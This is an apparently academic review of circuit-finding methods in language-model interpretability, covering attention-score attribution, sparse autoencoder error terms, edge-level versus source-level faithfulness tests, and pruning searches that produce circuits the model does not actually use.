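Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention is not the crux of the computation, and report many other cases in which attention makes their graphs "essentially useless". In one, the text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but it omits the important step, in which a head attends to "Sally" because the word before it was also "Aunt".

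Another case is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question, and that path may well be correct. But the graph does not show how the model picked out 1945, so it does not support a claim about how the model answers the question.

### Tracing why heads attend where they do

Four months later, many of the same researchers published a method for filling this gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is a product of the streams at two positions:

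score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

Here x_q is the stream at the position that attends, x_k is the stream at the position it may attend to, and W_QK combines the head's query and key weights. They write each stream as a sum of sparse autoencoder features, a bias and an error term, and multiply out the product. Two features with directions v_i and v_j and activations a_i and a_j contribute

a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j)

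to the score. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the term in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3. The method also divides each edge of the graph among the heads that carry it, so a researcher can see which heads' scores need explaining.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, one group of heads marks the first "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially names of aunts or uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the feature for such names only where these heads compute their keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

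They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention patterns of all other heads. They suspect that other heads normally compensate by attending to "Sally" when the altered heads stop doing so. Freezing the patterns prevents this compensation, so it can make a few heads look more decisive than they are when the model runs normally.

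For the multiple-choice question, the new method found a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. This feature causes the heads that carry the letter to the output to attend to that option. Suppressing the feature there and adding it to another option changed the model's answer. This supports a mechanism for which the earlier paper had only suggestive evidence.

In one example, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that lead to the answer receive strong input from similar features on the word "banana", and the differences between these inputs do not explain the result. The heads that carry the information differ, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one where these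 heads compute their queries, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". A graph with fixed attention patterns includes the effects of where these heads attend but doesn't explain why they attend there.

The new method explains attention scores better than attention patterns, because the softmax makes positions compete. Kamath and colleagues can list the contributions at every position, but they still have to look for the important competing positions by hand. Error terms also limit what the method can explain. In the multiple-choice example, they hid the inputs from other tokens that would explain how the model worked out the correct answer.

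*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) addresses the competition between positions. Its method, ACC++, looks for the signals that change the attention weight after the softmax. According to the conference version, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, the method needs only one run of the model and doesn't require replacing any of the model's layers.

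Applying ACC++ to many indirect-object prompts in three language models revealed no single circuit for the task. The circuits varied with prompt structure but fell into groups. This fits the wide variation between prompts in the retest of the original circuit. One fixed list of heads for the whole task may therefore combine several ways of choosing where to attend.

### Error terms in sparse feature circuits

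Marks and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to write an activation x as

x = Σ f_i v_i + b + ε

where f_i is the activation of feature i, v_i its direction, b a constant and ε the error. They keep ε as a node, so that adding everything up gives exactly the original activation. In their autoencoders for Pythia-70M, the errors account for 1% to 15% of the variance of the activations.

These errors are in the ablation set, unlike the MLP layers in the indirect-object test. The difficulty is that an error term can be any vector in a 512-dimensional stream, whereas a feature contributes one number times a fixed direction. At each token position, the model has 19 error terms, one for the embedding and three for each of the six layers. Keeping all of them would add only 19 nodes to a circuit, but those nodes would contain 19 × 512 = 9,728 numbers that nobody has interpreted.

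For subject-verb agreement, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. Marks and colleagues point out that this comparison is unfair to neurons because the feature circuits contain error terms, so they repeated the test without those terms. Removing the error terms for attention and MLP outputs did limited damage. Also removing those for the residual stream, which "severely disrupts the model," lowered the best score any circuit could reach.

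They also measured how much each autoencoder's errors matter on ordinary text. They replaced one activation at a time with its reconstruction, which removes a single error term, and recorded the rise in the model's loss. The ranges in the table cover the six layers. Setting the activation to zero also raises the loss, and the last column shows how much of that rise the reconstruction avoids.

| Activation | Variance captured | Rise in loss without the error term | Damage avoided relative to zero ablation |
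|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 96% | 0.17 | 98% |
| Attention outputs | 83–92% | 0.01–0.05 | 93–99% |
| MLP outputs | 85–99% | 0.06–0.15 | 88–99% |
| Residual stream | 85–96% | 0.24–0.58 | 92–97% |

Reconstruction errors do the most damage in the residual stream, probably because everything later layers read passes through the reconstruction. Errors in an attention or MLP output affect only what that component adds to the stream.

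The table also shows that a small amount of unexplained variance can matter a lot. In two of the residual stream layers, the autoencoder captures 96% of the variance, yet removing the remaining 4% raises the loss by 0.55 and 0.58. The percentages in the last column can be falsely reassuring because they are relative to the damage from zeroing. The reconstruction avoids 94% of that damage for one attention layer and one residual stream layer, but the loss rises by 0.03 in the first and 0.55 in the second. Zeroing the attention output raises the loss by about 0.5, whereas zeroing the whole stream raises it by about 9.

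A test in the other direction supports the feature circuits. Marks and colleagues ablated a few feature nodes but left all the error terms in place, and the model could no longer do the task. The error terms therefore do not contain a hidden second mechanism that can do the task alone. The two results are compatible if the task needs both the features and the error terms.

The forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports a stronger dependence on error terms in Gemma 2 2B, a larger model from Google. On agreement across a relative clause, removing the residual stream's error terms from the circuit completely destroyed performance. The post argues that including these black-box nodes defeats the purpose of looking for an interpretable circuit, and that better autoencoders may never eliminate the error.

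Marks and colleagues have good reason to keep the error terms, since dropping them would hide how much the features miss. They call the errors components "not yet captured" by the autoencoders and acknowledge that these remain uninterpretable. Results obtained with the errors kept support a claim about which features matter given those errors, but a claim that the features explain the behaviour would need a high score without them.

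For their detailed case study, they annotated a circuit of 86 nodes to keep the number of features manageable. They describe it as an interpretable algorithm by which Pythia-70M selects verb forms. The features do suggest such an algorithm, but the circuit's normalized faithfulness is 0.21, meaning it closes only about a fifth of the gap between the empty circuit and the full model. Because they measured faithfulness from layer 2 onwards, the first two of the model's six layers also kept running.

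### Error terms in attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues directly compared results with and without error terms. To test an 18-layer language model without them, they replaced all its MLP layers with their largest cross-layer transcoder, which has 10 million features, and let attention run normally. The most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts, which were fairly hard ones that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

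The graphs are built by adding back, as a constant, the part of each MLP output that the features don't reproduce, and by freezing attention patterns and normalization scales. This guarantees that the result matches the original model on every prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features work as the model does.

The constants also stay the same when a researcher changes a feature, although the real model would recompute everything after it. One layer after a change, the effects in the graph's version and in the real model have a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The differences grow over later layers. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization scales are partly responsible for errors in the size of the effects.

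Two scores measure how much a graph depends on error terms. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, which is different from the completeness of a circuit. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens. In one example, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37.

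The two scores can differ so much because errors enter at every step. If 80% of the input to each node comes from non-error nodes, a path with two steps retains 0.8² = 64% of the influence, and one with four steps retains 0.8⁴ = 41%. Graphs from separate transcoders have longer paths, which in another example averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 for the cross-layer version.

Making a graph small enough to read leaves out still more. In an example about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, while the version at the default setting had 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. These scores treat the removed nodes as errors, so they reflect what the smaller graph leaves out.

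Ameisen and colleagues call their circuits "only a partial description of the model's computation". How much the missing part matters depends on the prompt. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a request with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

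## Keeping whole components or only selected connections

Parts that a search never tried to remove, such as MLP layers or embeddings, can contribute to a circuit's performance. Connections that the search did remove can also contribute if researchers find the circuit as a set of edges but test it by keeping whole components, which switches those connections back on.

### Two tests of the same edges

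Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish two ways to test a set of edges. In edge-level evaluation, the selected edges carry the values that components compute in the current run, and all other edges carry replacement values. In source-level evaluation, the researcher keeps all the outgoing edges of any component where at least one selected edge starts.

Suppose a search returns a circuit with four edges:

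1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → output

Component 1 is the embedding. Each of the four components has ten outgoing edges, so source-level evaluation keeps 40 edges, while edge-level evaluation keeps 4. The researcher would report a circuit of four edges in both cases.

Most of the 36 extra edges have no effect, because they lead into components outside the circuit, whose outputs the test replaces anyway. Only edges to the output or to another of the four components matter. There can be at most ten of these, including the four that the search selected.

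The other six can still change the result. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4. Component 4's edge to the output supplies 1 of this, and component 2's unselected edge to the output supplies 2. If replaced edges contribute nothing and the other signals stay the same, the circuit scores 1/4 = 25% at edge level and 3/4 = 75% at source level.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend treating source-level scores as an upper bound. This is usually sensible, but an unselected edge can carry a signal against the right answer, so ablating it can raise the score. When Miller and colleagues retested the indirect-object circuit, for instance, it scored higher with edge ablation than with node ablation.

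Source-level tests are easier to run, since the researcher replaces each component's output once instead of preparing a separate input for every component that receives it. The researchers who found the docstring circuit proposed specific edges but tested only the heads, because they had no software for editing edges. Conmy and colleagues later tested both the head and edge versions with resample ablation. In the table, a positive logit difference favours the right variable name, and a lower divergence means the output probabilities are closer to the full model's.

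| Version | Edges | Logit difference | Divergence from full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Eight heads with all their connections | 464 | −0.62 | 0.83 |
| Proposed edges only | 37 | −1.6 | 1.1 |
| ACDC circuit | 98 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

Keeping all 464 connections brought the hand-made circuit closer to the full model, but the circuit still favoured wrong names on average. The ACDC circuit did better with about a fifth as many connections, so most of the 464 were unnecessary. But the model needs some connections that are not among the 37 proposed.

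### Circuits for common and rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the difference between the two tests in a much larger experiment. Their main question was whether a model uses different circuits for common and rare words.

Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The correct next word is the target, so the model has to find where the five words first appeared and copy the word that followed them. All the words in a prompt come from one of four bands, defined by how often words occur in the models' training data. Within a band, the most common words are about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest. A control condition draws from all four bands and picks common words more often. For the corrupted prompts, the researchers replaced the five repeated words with other words from the same band.

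Running ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three separate sets of prompts for each of the five conditions, produced 75 circuits. On average, the circuits kept 31% of the edges in the smallest model and 2.8% in the largest.

In the four larger models, every edge-level circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Ablating the circuit and keeping everything else reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the others. Each circuit also outperformed 100 random sets with the same number of edges, but this is a weak test because the random edges did not have to form connected paths from input to output.

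The circuits seemed to differ by word frequency. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number found in either. In the largest model, overlap averaged 0.385 for circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 for those from different bands. The gap was small in all five models, between 0.013 and 0.032, but statistically clear. In the four largest models, circuits for rarer words were also larger. Only 27% of the edges in the largest model's circuits occurred in all five conditions.

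### How much the unselected edges add

Bayat Makou and colleagues call the edges found in all five conditions the universal core. They used resample ablation to test how well this core alone performs the task at both levels. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Complete circuits, edge level | Core, edge level | Core, source level | Difference for the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
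| Pythia-70M | 41.7% | 29.5% | 51.3% | 22 points |
| Pythia-160M | 92.2% | 61.8% | 95.4% | 34 points |
| Pythia-410M | 96.4% | 51.4% | 98.9% | 48 points |
| Pythia-1B | 93.1% | 41.7% | 99.1% | 57 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | 87.9% | 12.4% | 97.4% | 85 points |

In the largest model, the core looks almost perfect at source level but fails on seven prompts out of eight when only its own edges are on. In every model, the core tested at source level outperforms the complete circuits tested at edge level. A researcher who used only the source-level test would not notice anything missing. The core omits many edges but includes 48% to 91% of the circuits' components, depending on the model, so keeping all their outgoing edges restores much of what the core lacks.

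The 85-point inflation applies to the core, not to complete circuits, although Bayat Makou and colleagues describe it in their introduction as inflation of "apparent circuit accuracy". Complete circuits in the largest model already reach 87.9% at edge level, so a source-level test could add at most about 12 points. For the other models above 70M, it could add at most 4 to 8 points. The inflation is therefore worst for incomplete circuits, which a faithfulness test most needs to detect.

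The gap also depends on the replacement value. With zero ablation, edge-level accuracy in the three largest models fell to at most 0.5%, while source-level accuracy stayed between 35% and 90%.

### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

If common and rare words needed different mechanisms, a circuit found for one frequency band should fail on the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by running every circuit on the prompts of all five conditions. In the largest model, circuits averaged 88% accuracy on their own condition and 86% on the others. The difference was about two or three percentage points in every model.

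These averages hide a larger difference between directions. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands scored 71.7% on the rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since the circuits for rare words contain most of the edges in the others. This explanation is plausible, but it implies the smaller circuits lack something the model needs for rare words.

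In a second test, they added each band's remaining edges to the core. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on the band itself and by 73.3 points on the other conditions, so 97% of the benefit transferred. In the smallest model, 81% did. The paper describes the added edges as those found in only one condition, but it also reports that such edges contribute almost nothing, and the gain equals the accuracy gap between the core and the complete circuits in every model. The numbers make more sense if the test added every edge outside the core, including those that several bands share. In that case, the high transfer is less surprising and shows little about edges unique to one band.

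Repeated searches within a band provide better evidence. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for the same band. Yet circuits were about as accurate on the prompts from another search as on the prompts used to find them, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models. If two searches for the same mechanism can return edges that differ this much, a difference in edges is not enough to show that two mechanisms exist.

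Redundancy can explain this. Suppose either of two routes can copy the word on its own. A search that tests edges one at a time can remove the first route because the second still works, but then it has to keep the second. Small differences between prompts can change which route survives. Bayat Makou and colleagues see direct support for two explanations, that the search is unstable and that several circuits pass the same tests. They are less certain that the model has several independent copying mechanisms.

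Circuits from Hanna and colleagues' gradient-based method also showed no consistent advantage on their own band. Their overlap with the circuits from ACDC was only 0.28 to 0.60. Another check was to swap the residual stream at the last token position between prompts. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in stream at least 94% of the time, whether or not the prompts came from the same band. But swapping worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer, so the swaps are weaker evidence about how the model found it.

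### A task with two known mechanisms

A transfer test is informative only if it can also detect real differences. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt indicates which rule to use. Under one rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy the token after it. Under the other, it must ignore the earlier text and answer from a memorized table.

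Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not the memorized answers, while ablating the MLP layers there damaged the memorized answers but not copying. The researchers therefore knew before searching for circuits that these six models used different components for the two rules.

ACDC and the transfer tests then detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other, and transfer was slightly negative (−6%).

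The control shows that the method can detect a clean division between heads and MLP layers, but common and rare words could differ in subtler ways, such as in which features a shared head reads. The main experiment also could not reliably detect an advantage smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the basic transfer tests on subject-verb agreement, with another 75 circuits, and again found broad transfer. This time, the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and transfer was better in the opposite direction in four of the five models. They did not repeat the source-level comparison, so the inflation figures come from one task in one family of models.

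These results make it harder to interpret studies that compare circuits by overlap alone. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of language models used as graders, finds that circuits for different tasks share many more components than edges. It concludes that the tasks reuse components but connect them in partly different ways.

Some of that gap would appear even if the edges were chosen at random. Suppose two circuits contain the same 20 components, and each has 50 of the 190 possible edges between them, picked at random. On average they share 50 × 50 / 190 ≈ 13 edges, so their edge overlap is about 13/87 ≈ 0.15, although their component overlap is 1. The study attributes low edge overlap in larger models to many equivalent pathways. Testing each task's circuit on the other tasks would help show whether the pathways are equivalent.

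### Turning important nodes into edges

Some algorithms score nodes, so researchers must convert the scores into edges to compare them with edge-based methods. The usual conversion joins every pair of important nodes. If the true circuit is a chain of ten nodes, it has 9 edges, but joining every pair gives 10 × 9 / 2 = 45. An algorithm that found exactly the right nodes would therefore appear to have included 36 wrong edges.

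Conmy and colleagues used this conversion when they compared ACDC with two node-based methods. Subnetwork Probing learns a mask for each component by gradient descent, and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components using gradients. Miller and colleagues point out that these methods may rank edges incorrectly after the conversion, because two nodes can both be important while the edge between them is not. In their retest on compiled models, they scored edges directly, which avoided this problem.

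Conmy and colleagues also scored the methods on nodes, a comparison they considered fairer to the two rival methods. The table lists the AUC, roughly the chance that an item from the reference circuit ranks above one from outside it. All scores use replacement values from corrupted prompts.

| Task | Edges: ACDC | Edges: Subnetwork Probing | Edges: HISP | Nodes: ACDC | Nodes: Subnetwork Probing | Nodes: HISP |
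|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | 0.950 | 0.928 | 0.881 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.890 | 0.827 | 0.642 |
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.668 |
| X-Proportion | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 | 0.750 | 0.818 | 0.909 |

On the three language tasks, ACDC comes first whether the score counts edges or nodes, so the conversion does not explain its lead. On X-Proportion, it ties for first on edges and comes last on nodes. That task also used a reference circuit meant for zero ablation, so both the conversion and the choice of reference circuit affect its scores.

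The reference circuits had a similar problem. Conmy and colleagues converted the indirect-object circuit into edges by connecting every head in one group with every head in the next, then adding all connections between these heads and the MLP layers, inputs and outputs. This turned the 26 heads into a circuit of 1,041 edges. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that such references probably include unnecessary edges. A method that finds only the necessary edges would score lower for omitting the others, while methods that join every pair of nodes might benefit. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) counts edges in the same way for the same two rival methods.

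Gao and colleagues also mask nodes but report the number of edges. They keep every edge between the remaining nodes active during the test, so the count matches the circuit they tested. But counting all these edges probably includes more unnecessary ones in dense models than in sparse models. Searching over individual edges might therefore shrink the dense circuits more and reduce the reported 16-fold difference.

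### Choosing between the tests

The right test depends on the claim. If researchers claim that certain heads are enough for a task, they can keep all connections between those heads and use a source-level test. The same applies when they want to choose which heads to train, as Nur'aini and colleagues did. In both cases, they should report the number of components or count all the edges that stayed on.

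A claim about connections needs an edge-level test. Miller and colleagues make this a general rule for any circuit specified as a set of edges. In the example at the start, a researcher could report 4 edges with a score of 25% or 40 edges with a score of 75%, but not 4 edges with a score of 75%. Running both the edge-level and component-level tests is also useful, because a large gap between their scores shows that the components rely on connections missing from the proposed circuit.

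Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend comparing circuits between conditions with edge-level transfer tests and at least three searches per condition, or five for models with a billion parameters or more. Keeping only the edges found in most searches removes much of the noise.

Edge-level evaluation can still keep more than the task needs. In these experiments, ACDC kept or removed each edge at all token positions together. If two bands use the same edge at different positions, the same circuit supports both, and the transfer test cannot detect the difference. That would require a search that treats each position separately.

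## Pruning searches that find circuits the model does not use

A pruning search removes components as long as the circuit can still do the task. Each removal also changes the inputs to the remaining components. A small, accurate circuit found this way may therefore be the mechanism the model uses, or a new one the search created from the model's components.

### How removing parts can build a new mechanism

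Suppose one component adds 5 to the logit difference between the right and the wrong answer, another subtracts 5, and the rest of the model adds 2.

| Removed | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Neither component | 2 |
| Both components | 2 |
| Only the one that adds 5 | −3 |
| Only the one that subtracts 5 | 7 |

Removing either component alone changes the output by 5, but removing both changes nothing, so a researcher who ablates everything outside the circuit at once would call both irrelevant. A search free to ablate them separately can keep the helpful component and drop the other, which raises the logit difference to 7, more than three times the full model's.

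Pruning can also expose information that cancels out in the intact model. Suppose a neuron receives +1 from one component and −1 from another when a name is female, and −1 and +1 when it is male. The two inputs always add up to 0, so the neuron's input doesn't depend on gender. If the search removes one of the two components, the neuron becomes a gender detector, which it wasn't in the intact model. Mean ablation doesn't prevent this. With equal numbers of male and female names, each component's average is 0, so replacing one component with its average leaves the other uncancelled.

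How often a search finds such combinations by chance depends on how many it can explore. A model with 10,000 nodes has more than 10^87 different sets of 30. Gao and colleagues ran 256 pruning jobs for each model-task pair to tune the search settings, and report that results were poor at first and improved dramatically. Learning the masks also produced much smaller circuits than keeping the nodes with the highest gradient-based importance. Smaller circuits are an advantage if they are closer to what the model does, but a stronger search is also better at finding accidental combinations.

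### Masks on random networks

In the extreme case, masking can produce good performance from a network that has no mechanism to find. Jacob Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* cites earlier work in which similar masks made networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks. Those weights were untrained, so the ability must have come from the choice of what to remove. Williams and colleagues also learned masks that classify digits using random hidden layers, which supports the same conclusion.

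A commenter under the post asked whether this was just the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that would learn well by themselves. The commenter offered an analogy: a big enough heap of scrap metal will contain some piece that happens to work as a screw, yet the shape of a real screw is still a clue to what it is for. Drori replied that the hypothesis is about subnetworks that are then trained, whereas the masks on random networks worked without any training, and the commenter conceded this.

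The screw argument still has some force. Masks on trained networks may find something real even though masks also succeed on random networks, but success at the task is not enough to tell whether they do.

### Replicating the weight-sparse circuits

Drori looked for the same problem in trained models, by repeating the main experiments of Gao and colleagues on a smaller scale. The models had two layers and learned from two billion tokens of simple stories. One was dense, with 128 residual channels. The three sparse ones had 1,024 to 4,096 channels, and between one weight in 64 and one in 500 was nonzero. Drori used three tasks:

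- **Pronouns:** continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she".
- **Indirect objects, simplified:** continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her", matching the first name.
- **Question marks:** end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop. Drori kept only sentences that the dense model already handled confidently.

The central finding held on the first two tasks. On the question-mark task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the reduction was smaller. The models did not all have the same number of nonzero weights, so the comparison is rougher than the original.

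The circuits also looked interpretable. In the question-mark circuit, a value channel is positive on words like "why", "do" and "can" and negative on pronouns, and the head attends more to earlier tokens than to later ones. The head's output is therefore positive on "do you", where the question word comes first and dominates, and negative on "you do", where the pronoun dominates. Drori suspects that this explanation is incomplete, because the keys only roughly decrease with position.

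These descriptions come from activations in the pruned model. The trouble started when Drori compared them with the original.

### Thirty nodes for a nonsense task

In one test, Drori changed the correct answers on the pronoun task to follow a nonsensical rule that a model trained on stories has no reason to learn. The next word had to be "when" if the prompt had a female name and "is" if it had a male name, so the target for "when rita went to the woods," was "when".

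Pruning still found a circuit for the task. With about 30 nodes, the circuit had a task loss below 0.05, which Drori equates with over 95% accuracy. The loss covered the whole vocabulary, so the circuit had to favour the two arbitrary words over every other token as well as choose between them.

The model represents gender, which probably helps the search find a circuit the model does not use. Any node that carries gender information also has small side effects on the logits of unrelated words, and a search can collect nodes whose side effects happen to add up in the right direction. The final normalization can then amplify their combined effect.

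The ordinary pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which Drori finds somewhat reassuring. The gap suggests that pruning does benefit from mechanisms the model has learned. But the test also shows roughly how large a circuit the search can build without them, so in these models a 30-node circuit with a low loss is weak evidence of a learned mechanism. Drori ran this test with zero ablation. With mean ablation, the ordinary task took about 100 nodes, and judging that number would require the size of a nonsense circuit also found with mean ablation.

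Other researchers could use the same control by shuffling the answers of their own task, repeating the search with the same settings and reporting the sizes of both circuits.

### Circuits that work differently from the model

The circuit for ordinary pronouns uses a single attention head. In the intact model, this head attends mainly to the name when it runs at the last token. The pruned circuit contains no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token.

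The circuit works anyway because its two value channels respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so an average over the whole sentence mostly reflects the name. In a seven-token sentence, the name gets a seventh of the attention instead of, say, nine tenths. This weakens the signal, but normalization can compensate. In the intact model, the head's other value channels presumably carry information about other words, so the head has to attend selectively. Pruning removed those channels, so the circuit no longer needs the attention pattern. Drori concludes that the circuit misses a crucial part of what the model was doing.

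Drori also found nodes whose activations meant different things before and after pruning:

| Node | In the pruned model | In the original model |
|---|---|---|
| A first-layer node in an indirect-object circuit | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| An attention output in an indirect-object circuit | At the last token, shows the gender of the first name | At the last token, does not depend on the first name |
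| An MLP output in a question-mark circuit | Negative on questions, about zero otherwise | Does not distinguish questions from statements |

The change in the first-layer node may be fairly harmless. The node's value is higher for male names than for female names in both models, so pruning may only have removed an input that was the same for all names. The other two changes are more serious because the pruned circuit relies on information that those nodes do not carry in the original model. Cancellation could cause this, as with the neuron that became a gender detector, though Drori does not trace the cause.

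### One hundred searches and two rules

A circuit that has captured the model's mechanism should make the same choices as the model on new prompts. In Drori's indirect-object prompts, the two names always had opposite genders, so two rules gave the right answer:

- Choose the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Choose the pronoun that does not match the second name.

The rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", matching the first name's gender gives "him", while choosing the opposite of the second name's gender gives "her". The model Drori examined was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it mainly followed the first name.

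Drori pruned this model 100 times, changing only the random starting masks and the order of the data, and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. On same-gender prompts, many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero. They implemented the rule about the second name, which the model does not follow. Other runs with the same settings behaved quite differently on these prompts. A researcher who ran the search once could have got either kind of circuit, and could not have told which from the loss on the original prompts. Freezing the normalization scales did not reliably solve the problem.

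The training prompts could not distinguish the two rules, but the search was supposed to discover which rule the model uses, and the model's weights contain that information. The model may have weak versions of both rules. Its accuracy is eight points lower when the names share a gender, as one would expect if the second name had a small influence. If so, the search may have produced some circuits by isolating and amplifying a minor mechanism instead of creating a new one, but those circuits would still mispredict the model.

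### Defences of the original circuits

When Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit, performance collapsed, and Drori's results do not overturn this finding. The check rules out circuits made of nodes that the model doesn't need, but it cannot show that the nodes do the same job in the circuit as in the model. The pronoun circuit would probably pass even though it leaves out the attention pattern, because the intact model also needs value channels that respond to names.

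Better evidence comes from predictions about the unpruned model. The bracket-counting circuit of Gao and colleagues also contains a head that attends almost equally to every token. It averages a signal for open brackets over the text, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If the full model does the same, two tricks should fool it:

- An unmatched open bracket in a comment before a flat list should raise the average, so that the model closes the list with two brackets.
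- A very long nested list should dilute the average, so that the model closes it with only one.

Both tricks worked on the full model, and the dilution also worked on dense models of similar ability. These tests support the explanation much more strongly than a low loss after pruning does, because they ran with nothing ablated. But they cover only one carefully studied circuit, and Gao and colleagues chose their three case studies because they seemed simple.

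According to Drori's post, the results "only show that the pruning algorithm is flawed" and are little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. Drori suggests finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the search to optimize for it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Until someone does this, the size advantage is established only for the circuits that this kind of search can find.

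The problem may extend to other methods. A commenter who had worked on parameter decomposition reported similar results when pruning its subcomponents. They wrote that, with enough nodes to choose from, one can get almost any result by ablating important nodes that cancel each other out. They suspected that recent work on neuron circuits might have the same problem but had not checked. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful, because researchers do not prune them by directly minimizing the task loss, but would like someone to test this too.

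### Requiring the circuit to survive partial removal

The remedy the commenter favours goes back to Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, the first paper on parameter decomposition. It splits a network's parameters θ into components P that add up to θ, and calls a component inactive on an input if the network doesn't need it there. Being able to remove all inactive components together is not enough. The output must also stay the same when one removes them partly and in any combination:

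f(x | Σ m_c P_c) ≈ f(x | θ) for every choice of m_c between s_c and 1

Here m_c is the strength at which component c runs, and s_c is 1 for active components and 0 for inactive ones.

Braun and colleagues give an example that passes the weaker test but means nothing. Take a set of expert networks, each good at one of the model's tasks but unrelated to how the model does it. Then add one more component, equal to θ minus the sum of the experts. The components now add up to the model, and on every input a single expert is enough. The stricter test exposes the trick. If one expert P₁ runs at full strength and everything else at half strength, the parameters are

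P₁ + ½(θ − P₁) = ½(P₁ + θ)

This is the average of two unrelated networks, which will usually do neither network's job.

Nobody can check every combination, so Braun and colleagues estimated the importance of components from gradients. They also treated the biases as a component that was active on every input, which put them outside the test altogether. In their later work on a language model, Bushnaq and colleagues ablated subcomponents directly. If g is a subcomponent's estimated importance, between 0 and 1, its strength during a test is

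m = g + (1 − g) · r

with r also between 0 and 1. A subcomponent of importance 1 always runs at full strength, and one of importance 0 can run at any strength. In stochastic ablation, r is random. In adversarial ablation, a second optimizer, the adversary, chooses r by gradient ascent to make the output as different from the original as possible.

In the example of the components that contribute +5 and −5, ablating both at random strengths would typically change the logit difference by about 2. The adversary would change it by 5 by removing the first component and keeping the second. Either test would show that the two components matter.

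Random ablation is much less sensitive than adversarial ablation when many small contributions cancel. Suppose 100 components each add 0.1 and another 100 each subtract 0.1. Ablating each by a random amount typically moves the total by only about 0.4, because the changes largely average out. An adversary can shift it by 10 by removing all the positive contributions. Bushnaq and colleagues saw a similar gap in practice when they trained a decomposition using only random ablations. An adversary could find combinations of ablations that made the model worse than random.

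### Six subcomponents or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues then tested whether pruning still needs the adversary once the decomposition is finished. They used the prompt "The princess lost", after which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. One search looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that predicts "her" when all the others are off. The other search also required the prediction to hold under random and adversarial ablation of the rest. The table shows the probability of "her" in each test.

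| Search | Subcomponents | Rest switched off | Rest at random strengths | Rest set by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without adversary | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| With adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents do better than the full model when they run alone or with the others at random strengths, but an adversary can destroy the prediction. Random ablation during the search helped little. The resulting circuit had 14 subcomponents, and its prediction also fell below 0.0005 under the adversary.

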